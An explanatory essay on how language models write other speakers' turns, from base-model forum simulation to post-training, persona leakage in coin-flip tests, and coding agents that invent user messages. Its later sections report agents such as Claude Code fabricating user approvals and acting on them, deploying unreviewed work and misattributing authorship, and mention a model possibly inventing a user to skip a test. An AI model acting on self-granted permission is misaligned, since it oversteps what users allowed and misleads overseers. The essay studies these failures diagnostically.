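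Small errors add up over a thread, even if the model predicts each message from real earlier ones. If it gives each real message, on average, 5% less probability than it should, a thread of 20 messages gets only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the probability it should have. A difference too small to notice in one message can therefore be fairly obvious in a long thread, at least to a good classifier. Human readers may not benefit from the extra length. In the Collective Turing Test, they did best with threads of eight comments and worse with 16, perhaps because they got tired.

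An off-topic message spoils only one reply in a single-message test, but in a running thread it also becomes part of the context for the other participants' replies. If each message has a 5% chance of going off topic, the chance that at least one of the first 15 does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A good simulation might recover, since people on real forums do ask whether somebody has posted in the wrong thread. But a badly off-topic log is also unlike most of the training data, so the model's predictions may get worse as the thread continues.

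In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), AI agents add 15 comments to a Reddit discussion that starts with 0, 5, 15 or 25 real ones. Comparing the four conditions can show how much a simulation depends on the people who started the thread.

### Loops, drift and uniform voices

The clearest failure of base models in long exchanges is repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, respond to each other 25 times each. They ran 50 conversations that started from different sentences, and 35 ended in a loop. One began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and eventually became a list of local businesses the speaker liked to go to, including the pharmacy, the bank and the auto parts store.

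Some of the other 15 conversations drifted far from their subject, occasionally into computer code. Each model received only the other's latest output, at most 50 tokens long, so drift was to be expected. The text also had no speaker labels, and the sampling settings favoured likely tokens, which encourages repetition. A base model with a full chat log would have more context to keep it on the subject, so the 70% rate of loops shouldn't be applied to chat rooms.

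Repetition probably reinforces itself in simulated conversations. Once a phrase appears in the context, a model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, and each new appearance raises that probability further. Suppose the odds of a phrase appearing in the next message are 1 to 50 and triple every time it appears. After four appearances they are 81 to 50, a probability of 62%. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested this in models that talk aloud. Inserting the word "purple" more often into conversations where it had not come up made the models repeat it more often over the next 20 seconds.

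Participants can come to sound alike in much the same way, because a base model also treats its own earlier comments as evidence of what kind of thread it is writing. If the first two newcomers happen to be polite and vague, the third probably will be too.

*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a simulated thread can differ from a real one. In a real Reddit thread about a streaming service that kept signing the poster out, one user shared a workaround, another objected that a suggested fix lowered the picture quality, and a third told the poster to pay for their own subscription. In the simulated version, one user after another agreed that if it had worked yesterday, the app must be to blame. The simulated comments were also nearly all the same length.

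Yu and colleagues compared simulated threads with 9,817 real ones on 12 measures, including repeated wording, personal stories, disagreement and the depth of replies. A simulator passes a measure if two statistical tests show no significant difference from the real threads. Two existing simulators passed between 0% and 17% of the time. A new method passed 58% to 100% of the time, but it starts by analysing a complete real thread and planning a new one with a similar structure, so some of its realism comes from the real thread. Passing doesn't prove that the threads are equivalent, because a test can miss a difference when the sample is small.

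A post-trained model may write every user in its own style from the first comment, so uniform voices aren't always the result of accumulated errors. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) is better evidence of accumulation because it followed conversations between assistant models over time. Between the first three turns and turns 18 to 20, the measure of agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, while rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Debates between assistants tend to become friendlier. Base models may not share this tendency, since they learned from many forum arguments that never became friendlier.

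*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from the intended behaviour levelled off after a while in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations. Reminding the models of the goal reduced the drift. A chat log may already contain such reminders. If Oleg keeps bringing up the bus, for example, the model may be less likely to drift away from the hike.

### What do base models get wrong about people?

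Even when continuing a real conversation, base models sometimes write a message that doesn't fit or lose track of what the person wanted. In one MultiWOZ dialogue, the real user had just booked a restaurant and then asked for a college to visit, with its phone number, postcode and area. In the user's place, Mistral's base model congratulated the booking system and asked only for a college. It might have asked for the rest in its next message, but a test of single messages can't show whether it would. Kang and colleagues note that most dialogue in the training data is short or spread out over time, so models have relatively few examples of people pursuing a goal through a long conversation.

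Simulated people also know too much. A base model has learned from encyclopedias and textbooks as well as from people who haven't read them, and it has trouble leaving out what a particular person wouldn't know. It reproduces many typical mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. Instructions may not help much. In a study mentioned by The Decoder, telling models to act as weak or strong students changed their scores by less than one percentage point.

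Kang and colleagues are exploring a version of the tandem method to fix this. The selector would estimate the probability that the person knows a given fact, then use that as the probability of accepting a draft that relies on the fact. If one in five beginners knows how to light a camping stove, a simulated beginner would know it in a fifth of the runs. This only works if the selector's estimates of what beginners know are reasonably accurate.

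The training data also contains many statements about what people plan to do, which can mislead because people often do something else. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend moving the simulated conversation forward in time and asking the person what they did. For example, a model that has learned from such statements will readily have all of Priya's friends promise to be at the bus stop by nine. If the conversation moves to Sunday and somebody asks how the hike went, the model is more likely to write that Dana overslept.

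A base model learns most about the people who write most. If a forum has 1,000 members and ten of them write half the comments, a model that has learned the forum perfectly will write half its comments in the style of those ten. Its comments will match the forum's but badly misrepresent the forum's members, let alone people who never post. It is still an open question which groups a typical base model over- or under-represents. All five collections that Kang and colleagues used were in English.

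## What changes when a model is trained to be only one speaker?

A base model that continues the hikers' log will write Priya's lines as readily as Oleg's, while an assistant answers Priya and stops. Developers can get close to that behaviour without training the model, by changing the text it receives and cutting off its output. Post-training changes the model's probabilities, including some that developers didn't intend to change.

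### A transcript with a helpful party

Researchers at Anthropic used a 4,600-word prompt to turn base models of up to 52 billion parameters into rough assistants (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). The prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a human and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. The real user's question came after those conversations, so the most likely continuation was another helpful answer.

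Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning. None of its 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. We'd expect this if a model infers a speaker from earlier lines, since someone who has been considerate in 14 conversations probably won't help someone build a bomb. A shorter prompt with one sample conversation seemed to work less well when people compared the models in conversation. The researchers excluded models with no prompt from that comparison because such models would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.

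Ross, Muller and colleagues used the same technique at IBM with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code (*A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona*, 2023). Their prompt introduced a software expert called Socrates and gave a sample conversation. The first Socrates was overconfident and tended to quiz the user, so they rewrote the introduction to make him eager, helpful and humble. In the revised sample conversation, he replies "Well, above average" when the user calls him a genius.

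If anything, a prompt like this makes the user's turns more likely. After 14 conversations in which the human keeps replying to the assistant, a base model should predict another message from the human.

### Cutting off the output

The software therefore has to end the output before that message appears. Anthropic used the string "Human:" as its stop sequence. After finishing an answer, the model went on to write this label for the next speaker, and the software stopped it there. Ross and colleagues say that without a stop sequence, their model would have continued with the user's anticipated reply.

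A stop sequence hides the other speaker but doesn't change the model's probabilities. The software ends the output only after the model has started the human's turn, and if the stop sequence is removed, the model writes the rest of that turn. The software also cuts off an answer midway if it quotes a transcript containing "Human:", and it misses the human's turn if the model labels it "Person:" instead.

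The long prompt had its own drawback, which was that it took up context in every conversation. Askell and colleagues tried to train its effect into the model, using what they called context distillation. They minimised

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. p_θ learns to give X the same probabilities without the prompt as p₀ gave it with the prompt.

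Context distillation differs from training on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its context predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new document, though it will continue the pattern if someone begins counting. Context distillation is meant to make the model predict 64 without the list in its context. It came close with the assistant prompt, since people comparing the distilled and prompted models preferred the prompted one only about 53% of the time.

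### A template with its own markers

Current assistants use a chat template in place of a plain transcript. *Magpie* (2024) sets out the one for the post-trained version of Llama 3. If Priya asks that model about the bus, the whole exchange is still one string of text:

| Piece of the string, in order | Where it comes from | Scored in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Header: the word "user" between two special tokens | Software | No |
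| "When's the last bus back?" | Priya | No |
| End-of-turn token | Software | No |
| Header: the word "assistant" between two special tokens | Software | No |
| "18:40 on Saturdays." | Model | Yes |
| End-of-turn token | Model | Usually |

The last column describes common practice when developers train on an example like this one.

The template gives the software an unambiguous place to stop, because the end-of-turn token doesn't appear in ordinary prose, whereas "Human:" can. With the old stop sequence, the model had to begin the human's turn to end its own. The end-of-turn token is part of the assistant's turn, so the model can finish without writing anything for Priya. But the template's tokens mean very little to a base model that has never encountered them, so it has to learn them.

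### Which words count in training?

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives a typical version of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = −Σ mⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

This is the ordinary next-token loss with a mask, m, which is 1 for tokens in the assistant's turns and 0 for all others. The model still reads the user's message as context, but the loss doesn't depend on how well the model predicts that message.

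Suppose Priya's question has seven tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and the reply has six, each with a probability of 0.5. In pretraining, the question would contribute 7 × 2.303 ≈ 16.1 to the loss and the reply 6 × 0.693 ≈ 4.2. With the mask, only the reply's 4.2 counts, so predicting Priya's question better no longer lowers the loss, as it would have in pretraining.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for the mask: scoring the prompt wastes training signal, and it can lead the model to memorise prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that use tools. The developer scores the reasoning and the final answer, and masks tool results and web pages along with the user's messages. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes masking the control tokens as well as the user's instructions. The token that ends the reply still needs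 to be scored, or this stage won't teach the model when to stop.

The later stages also concentrate on the assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which the model replies to a prompt from a fixed dataset and only the reply receives a reward. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model, which limits how much the replies change. Like the reward, this penalty applies only to the replies, so post-training of this kind neither penalises the model for its version of the user nor does anything to preserve it.

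The end-of-turn token makes the model less likely to write the user's turn. Each training example rewards the model for writing this token when the answer is complete, so the token's probability at that point rises towards 1. If it reaches 0.999, one answer in 1,000 continues past the point where it should stop. A service that writes a million answers a day would then produce 1,000 with extra text, which could be a user message written by the model.

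### The Assistant axis

Post-training also changes the character the model writes as. *The Assistant Axis* looked for this character in the activations of post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard, a ghost and a hive. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, dropped those that didn't fit the role, and averaged the activations over the rest. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as itself.

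The Assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across the fully played roles

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the model towards its usual assistant character, and subtracting it pushes the model away. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered as Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant character, it answered as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and with stronger steering it answered as C-17, a coder who prayed to the god of the code.

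Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so the existence of one proves little. The researchers found better evidence by computing the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the default assistant. This direction has ghosts and bards at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, and it was similar to the first. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 (1 would mean identical directions) at the middle layer of each model.

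Something like this direction exists before post-training. The researchers took the axis from post-trained models, added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and similar professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have linked an AI character to an existing direction for helpful people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from a base model still steered the post-trained versions, although each stage of training changed their effect.

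The assistant's character isn't fixed either. In simulated therapy sessions and conversations about AI self-awareness, the three models drifted towards the other end of the axis. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training ties a model to this character only loosely. But all these measurements concern the character who answers Priya, so we can't tell from them how well the model could still write Priya's messages.

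### What happens without the chat format?

One way to find out what remains after this training is to remove the chat template. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that identify a user's message. Claude closed the quotation and continued with several lines of settings from a Jupyter notebook, a file format for mixing code with text, including the Python version number. It had apparently treated the request as a string inside a file.

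A base model could easily have done the same. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, post-trained models usually resemble base models when they write outside a user–assistant dialogue. Kwon and Zou got post-trained models to write freely by removing the chat format, and the outputs also suggest this resemblance.

The chat template doesn't always stop a model from continuing a document instead of replying to the user. When a user sent only "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script for calling Anthropic's models. Programmers write that placeholder where a user's message will go, so the text was more likely to come from a script than from a conversation.

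There are exceptions in the other direction. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, again with no chat format. Claude changed the subject every time, whereas a pure predictor of documents would have continued the list.

### A coin flip on the human's turn

Marks and colleagues also found traces of the assistant in the human's words. They wrote a message in which the human offers Claude two tasks and lets a coin flip decide between them. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a script to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The human flips the coin, and the message stops just before the result.

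In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a human's message at the point where the human would report the result of a supposedly fair coin flip, which decided the task Claude would get. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test in 50 versions, pairing five tasks that Claude likes with five that it dislikes and assigning heads and tails both ways. Claude consistently favoured the result that led to the task it liked, while its base model typically gave that result a probability near 50%.

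A single company's model might have been a peculiar case. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models with 400 prompts, and measured the bias as

bias = average of P(harmless task) − P(harmful task)

A bias of 0 means the harmless task has a 50% chance, and a bias of 1 means it is certain. Base models stayed near 0, though the largest Qwen 2.5 was a mild exception. Among post-trained models, the bias was 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B (an 83% chance of the harmless task) but only 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B (54%). Larger models in a family generally had a stronger bias, though Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful task for reasons Nguyen couldn't explain.

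Ai2 publishes its models from each stage of post-training, so Nguyen could also see when the bias appeared. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, it was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. It never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, which was also trained with DPO. The Think model's pairs ranked the quality of reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's ranked chat replies, so the kind of preference probably matters more than DPO itself.

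The bias doesn't seem to come from what post-training taught these models about users. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, so a model that learned about users from it would predict more harmful requests, which is the opposite bias. Nguyen also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to give bad advice. Although the users in that training data made ordinary, harmless requests, training on risky financial advice moved the bias from +0.08 to −0.17, so the simulated human's coin now favoured the harmful task.

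The user's coin therefore seems to follow the assistant's preferences. Within each of six models, the harmful tasks that the assistant least wanted to do also tended to bias the coin most, with a pooled correlation of 0.62. These results don't show which of two explanations is right. The assistant's traits may spread into everything the model writes, which Marks and colleagues suggest calling "persona leakage", or the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out the way the assistant would like.

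### Can an assistant still write the user's next message?

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open post-trained models write a whole user message. Each model answered a question, then continued the text after the researchers added the header that opens a user's turn. Another language model judged whether the result was a grounded follow-up, meaning one that responded to something in the conversation. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers about 90% of the time.

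Some of the follow-ups were entirely believable. GLM-4.7, a Chinese open model, wrote two versions of a cover letter and then, as the user, complained that the concise one was too long. Most outputs were nothing like this, and each family of models had its own way of failing:

- Qwen3.5 repeated the user's original question in 78.5% of cases, often word for word.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss models repeated or continued the assistant's answer under the user's name in 70.2%.
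- GLM-4.7 wrote plans for answering the question in 43%, as if it were still the assistant.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.5-27B's rate of grounded follow-ups from 0% to 22%. The same underlying probabilities could produce both results. Suppose a model gives a 78% chance to an opening that repeats the question and 22% to one that reacts to the answer. The software would always choose the repeated question at temperature 0, but would choose the reaction in about a fifth of runs at temperature 1.

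Larger models weren't reliably better at this, even as they became much better at the mathematics:

| Qwen3.5 model, by parameters | Problems solved | Follow-ups at temperature 0 | Follow-ups at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 2 billion | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 122 billion | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
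| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

A low score here is hard to interpret, because a person who has just received the right answer to a school problem usually has nothing more to say. If the software requires another message, a new question would be reasonable, but the judge would count it as a failure. Repeating the same question would be odder. Shekkizhar and colleagues report no human follow-up rate for these problems. On two sets of conversations where real users had replied, follow-up rates were much higher, at 19% to 48%.

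Their truncation test addresses part of this problem. They removed about the last quarter of the assistant's answer, which gives any user a reason to write back. At temperature 0, the rate of follow-ups on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for gpt-oss-120b. In one example GLM-4.7 wrote, "Complete your answer." So what these two models write as the user depends on what the assistant has just written. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0% and kept repeating the question.

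Shekkizhar and colleagues consider whether the training data is the cause. If most training conversations end after one answer, the text after a user header will mostly be an opening question. But under the usual mask, the model isn't scored on predicting the user's text, so it would learn little from this pattern directly. The explanation is more plausible if the developers also scored the model on that text, or included whole chats in an earlier stage of training. The developers of these models haven't published the data needed to check this.

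Post-trained models are still good at writing a user's opening question. *Magpie* gives them only the header of a user's turn, and they fill in a plausible request. The method then collects these requests and the models' own answers as training data for other models. This data would be of little use if post-training had left the simulated user incoherent.

### Models trained to be the user

The same base model can also be trained to write the user's side of the conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on the users' messages from 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT. They gave the model, which they called UserLM-8b, a short summary of what each user wanted and a special token for ending the conversation.

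They then measured perplexity on real users' messages from a separate collection (lower is better):

| Model | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 14.9 | 7.4 |

UserLM-8b is clearly the best. The base model is the worst, which is more surprising because base models imitated users well in the tests by Kang and colleagues. The reason is probably that a base model starting a conversation has too little context to identify what kind of document it is in, whereas the post-trained model was trained on many messages to chatbots. The base model nearly catches up when it is given a summary of the user's aims, which supplies some of the missing context.

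The base model was a better starting point for simulating users. When Naous and colleagues trained the post-trained Llama 3 8B to write users' messages, its perplexity was 27.3, far worse than when they started from the base model. Training on a great many real users' messages didn't fully undo the effect of post-training on how the model simulated users.

Asking an assistant to play the user works poorly too. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. Someone who really needed to ask wouldn't know the answer either. When GPT-4o played the user, it declined to answer only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o was also very bad at judging when a user would end the conversation.

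The difference matters when testing assistants on simulated users. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b took two to seven turns to convey its request, repeated itself, and sometimes added new demands partway through.

### Erased, or only improbable?

If post-training erased the other speakers, a model would have to learn them again from scratch. Shekkizhar and colleagues have the best evidence against this. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples from longer conversations, scoring only the assistant's turns. Grounded follow-ups on a test of instruction-following rose from 1% to 48%. Training that never scored a single word from a user can hardly have taught the model how users react, so most of that ability must already have been there. (The model paid for it in mathematics,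 where its accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept its accuracy but reached only 10% on follow-ups.)

The strongest evidence for erasure comes from gpt-oss-120b, which produced grounded follow-ups on only 0.1% of the GSM8K problems, or about one in 1,319 attempts, even at temperature 1. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this to mean that the model never learned such replies for this kind of problem. But it produced them on 24% of the same problems when the answer broke off early, so it can write a user's reaction when the context prompts one.

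"Improbable" is therefore the better description of what happens to the other speakers, but the coin flip shows that post-training also changes how they behave when the model does write them. The base model's human flips a fair coin, while after post-training the human's coin tends to land the way the assistant would like. A post-trained model can still write Priya, but its Priya may have some of the assistant's tastes.

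## What does a user see when the model writes someone else's turn?

A person who types a question into a base model may get back more questions or a conversation among strangers. A question about the capital of France, for example, may be followed by other questions. "Why does my tent leak?" might produce a forum thread in which one member recommends seam sealer, a second mocks that advice, and a third tells them both to use the search function. The thread may contain a good answer, but it won't look like a chatbot's reply. It may also end with a thank-you that the model wrote as the person who asked.

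### A bot in a group chat

Suppose Priya adds a bot called Hob to the hikers' channel and runs it on a base model. When somebody mentions Hob, the bot's software copies the last 50 messages into the model's context, adds "Hob:" and posts whatever the model writes. In one message, Hob forecasts rain for Saturday, but the text continues with invented replies from Dana, who offers to bring a raincoat for the dog, and Oleg, who asks whether dogs need raincoats. The real Dana and Oleg are in the channel, so the mistake is obvious and mostly harmless.

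The invented line can still affect what comes next. The next time somebody mentions Hob, the software copies Hob's last message, including that line, back into the context. The line looks just like the ones Dana typed, so the model will probably write Dana as someone whose dog has a raincoat.

Priya could have the software stop at "Dana:", "Oleg:" or "Priya:", but a list of names misses any newcomer the model invents. Stopping at the first line break works whoever speaks next, but it limits Hob to one-line messages. The chat-room model from gurubot avoids the problem because all its characters are invented. It also marks which message each character is answering, so a program can display the replies as a thread.

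Llama 3.1 405B base would be a natural choice for a bot like Hob, but no one appears to have published an account of it running in a Discord server, with logs and settings, so we can't tell how often such a bot would write other people's turns.

### An assistant that doesn't stop

A wrong setting can make an assistant write both sides too. An assistant normally finishes with an end-of-turn token, but if the software is set to stop at a different token, the model keeps going. The most likely text after an assistant's turn is the header of a user's turn, then a user's message, then another answer, and the model can continue this way up to the maximum length. Somebody who asked about the last bus gets an answer followed by more questions they never asked, each with its own answer. Many interfaces hide special tokens, so the only visible sign of a new speaker may be the word "user" between two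 paragraphs.

Qwen3.5 models given a user's header mostly repeated the original question, so if one of them kept writing both sides of the chat, it might ask and answer the same question again and again.

If the software uses the wrong template and wraps messages in markers that the model never learned, the model may not recognise a conversation at all. A commenter on Young's *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes the extreme case, in which the tags are missing and the instructions and messages run together. If the last message is a request for an explanation of language models suitable for a five-year-old, a base model might continue with requests for one suitable for a six-year-old, and then a seven-year-old. The commenter has seen base models write the user's side like this many times.

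Faults of this kind are easy to spot because they affect nearly every answer. The harder cases appear once in hundreds of ordinary answers.

### The user's own voice

An early case of this rarer kind involved speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, processes text and audio in a single network and can reply aloud. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that on rare occasions during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one test, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*, it shouted "No!" and then continued its response in an imitation of the user's voice.

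DailyAI describes the model as continuing its own response, so the words may still have been the assistant's. In that case, the model stayed in its own turn and changed only the voice. It may instead have spoken the user's next turn, much as a base model writes Priya's next line.

OpenAI trained the model on replies in a few preset voices and added a separate classifier that checks the voice in the output as the model generates it. If the voice doesn't match the preset one, the software ends the conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of the deviations it flagged in English were real.

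That 96% depends on how common deviations were in the tests. If half the test conversations contained one, the classifier raised a false alarm in about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, the classifier would needlessly cut off about 40 conversations for each one it cut off correctly. OpenAI accepts that the classifier disconnects some conversations unnecessarily, especially in languages other than English.

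### "Please deploy"

The most serious cases come from coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands, often for hours at a time. An agent's harness is the software that assembles its context and runs its tools. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of the most widely known harnesses.

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026), a programmer, describes asking Claude Code in January 2026 to preview an article and list its five worst typos. Claude found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied that Dwyer had written the message, then fixed the typos and published the article again.

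In Dwyer's other example, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then wrote Dwyer's reply itself, in which he said this was enough, thanked Claude for solving a captcha, picked out a fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg, and promised to check the remaining routes by hand.

In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) relays a similar report from a Reddit user that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and attributed the instruction to the user. Another user's Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

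Young, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation Geodesic Research, and a colleague noticed the problem when they left Claude Code running unattended in a loop to check on the training of other models. Between checks, Claude sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:", which might ask it to monitor the training differently, and then did what the message asked. One of their examples came from Claude Opus 4.6 and the other from Opus 4.7.

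A commenter on Young's post described a case from March 2026. Claude had offered to commit some changes (save them to the project's history) and update a file of instructions. A notice arrived that a background task had finished, followed by a message saying yes to both and specifying a new default setting. The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed it. Claude agreed and reported that it had made no changes.

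In most of these cases, the user was due to reply. Claude had asked a question, finished a list or was waiting for something to happen. A base model would be likely to write the other person's line at that point. But a harness also delivers notices and starts new requests at these moments, so we can't tell from the timing whether the model or the harness caused the problem.

We also can't tell from the anecdotes how often this happens. Dwyer suspects that people notice only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. An invented "thanks, looks good" at the end of a task could easily go unnoticed.

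### Where do the messages come from?

**The model writes a user's turn.** Software normally stops generating at the special token that ends a turn, so an invented user message is more likely to reach the user if the model writes it as ordinary text inside its own turn. The plain label "Human:" in Young's examples fits this well. If the harness had confused the roles instead, there would be no obvious reason for the label to appear.

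One commenter on Young's post raises a more worrying possibility, that a model could avoid choosing between obeying instructions and cheating by inventing a user who lets it skip a test. The coin-flip experiments give this some support, since the simulated human's coin tended to favour the task the assistant preferred. But real users usually say yes when an agent offers to commit their work, so a model that simply predicted users well would also invent many approvals. Invented users don't always give permission, either. In the flight search, the invented Dwyer told Claude to stop.

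**The harness mislabels a message.** Dwyer originally thought that Claude Code was passing the model's internal messages back to it as the user's, which would explain why Claude was so sure that he had written them. Anthropic's interface made such a mistake plausible, because in 2025 its documentation allowed only "user" and "assistant" as roles for messages within a conversation. A harness that needed to insert a notice midway had no separate role for it. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a later option that lets developers insert messages under their own authority instead of the user's.

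Software sometimes mislabels a model's message as a person's. Aident's *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments* describes an agent that answered reviewers' comments through the user's GitHub account. The monitoring software treated each answer as a new comment from a person, so Claude replied to itself four times in one session.

Readers of Dwyer's article objected that people had reported similar confusion with other products and models, including ChatGPT. A bug in Claude Code can't explain those reports, though other harnesses may have their own bugs.

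**The model misreads who wrote earlier text.** Here every label is correct, but the model still attributes a passage to the wrong speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that writing style can outweigh role tags, so a model may treat a sentence that sounds like a user's instruction as one, wherever it appears. This could explain why Claude told Dwyer that the message was his, but not why the message existed. In the typo case, the model may therefore have made two errors, first writing the instruction and then mistaking its own words for Dwyer's.

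### Two bugs that looked like one

These causes are hard to tell apart on screen, as a case from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a May 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user running Claude Opus 4.7 reports several messages they never sent. One, which appeared after the agent had offered a set of options, was the Chinese for "I choose B", with a "Human:" label, the date and the time. Others read "[Stop]" or told the agent that its previous response had been interrupted and that it should continue.

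Cursor's staff replied in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that there were two known bugs. The request to continue came from Cursor's software, which sometimes added it after a reply that was already complete. The "Human:" label and the tags around the user's query came from the model, which was repeating parts of the format that Cursor wraps around real messages. Cursor hadn't escaped those tags, or altered them so that software would treat them as plain text. Together, the bugs caused a loop that used up some of the user's paid allowance. Cursor paid about $30 in compensation, but the user had already lost confidence and left.

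All of these messages looked the same to the user, but a software update could fix the requests to continue without affecting the invented choices. This is roughly what happened. Staff later wrote that the false requests to continue were much less common in newer versions, while they were still tracking the fake "Human:" messages.

The Cursor case also weakens the popular idea that mix-ups near the context limit come from the model losing track. Dwyer noticed that Claude's mix-ups seemed to happen near that limit, but in *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, staff say that the software bug also appeared more often in long sessions. In the case they were discussing, the context was about three-quarters full.

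Anthropic described a similar experience with another fault in an April 2026 postmortem. It traced complaints that Claude was forgetful and repetitive to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, as had automated tests.

### What would the logs show?

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs the model's raw output and the exact text of the next request, including the role given to each message:

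| Explanation | The model's raw output | The next request |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a user's turn | Contains the invented message | Has the message in the assistant's turn |
| The harness mislabels a message | Lacks the message, or has it as reasoning or a note to another agent | Has the message in a user's turn |
| The model misreads earlier text | Contains a later reply that credits the wrong speaker | Has every message under the correct role |

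A record of keyboard input would also help rule out the possibility that the user typed the message and forgot. Some incidents would fit two rows, for example if the model writes a fake user message and the harness then records it as a real one.

In the screenshot of the March case under Young's post, the false approval has the same bullet as Claude's output, while the user's protest has the symbol that marks typed input. This suggests that the model wrote the approval, though a harness could display a message one way and label it another. Claude's account of who wrote a message is weak evidence, since it told Dwyer that the message was his and told this other user that it wasn't theirs.

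Since June 2026, Claude Code has been able to log the text of the model's responses, according to Anthropic's release notes. The text is hidden by default unless the user's organisation already logs prompts, so many people who run into the problem will have only a screenshot of it.

### What has Anthropic reported?

Dwyer hoped that Anthropic would publish a postmortem, but none seems to have appeared. The nearest thing is a line in its July 2026 release notes. Notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to prevent the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This confirms that approvals nobody gave were appearing in transcripts and that agents could act on them, but it doesn't identify what was fabricating them. The fix closely matches the March case, in which the false approval came straight after a notice about a background task.

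Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 summarizes feedback from early users, which mentions overconfidence, unnecessary questions and a habit of telling people to go to bed, but no invented user messages. The testing focused on the model itself rather than on products such as Claude Code, so it could have missed a fault that depends on the harness.

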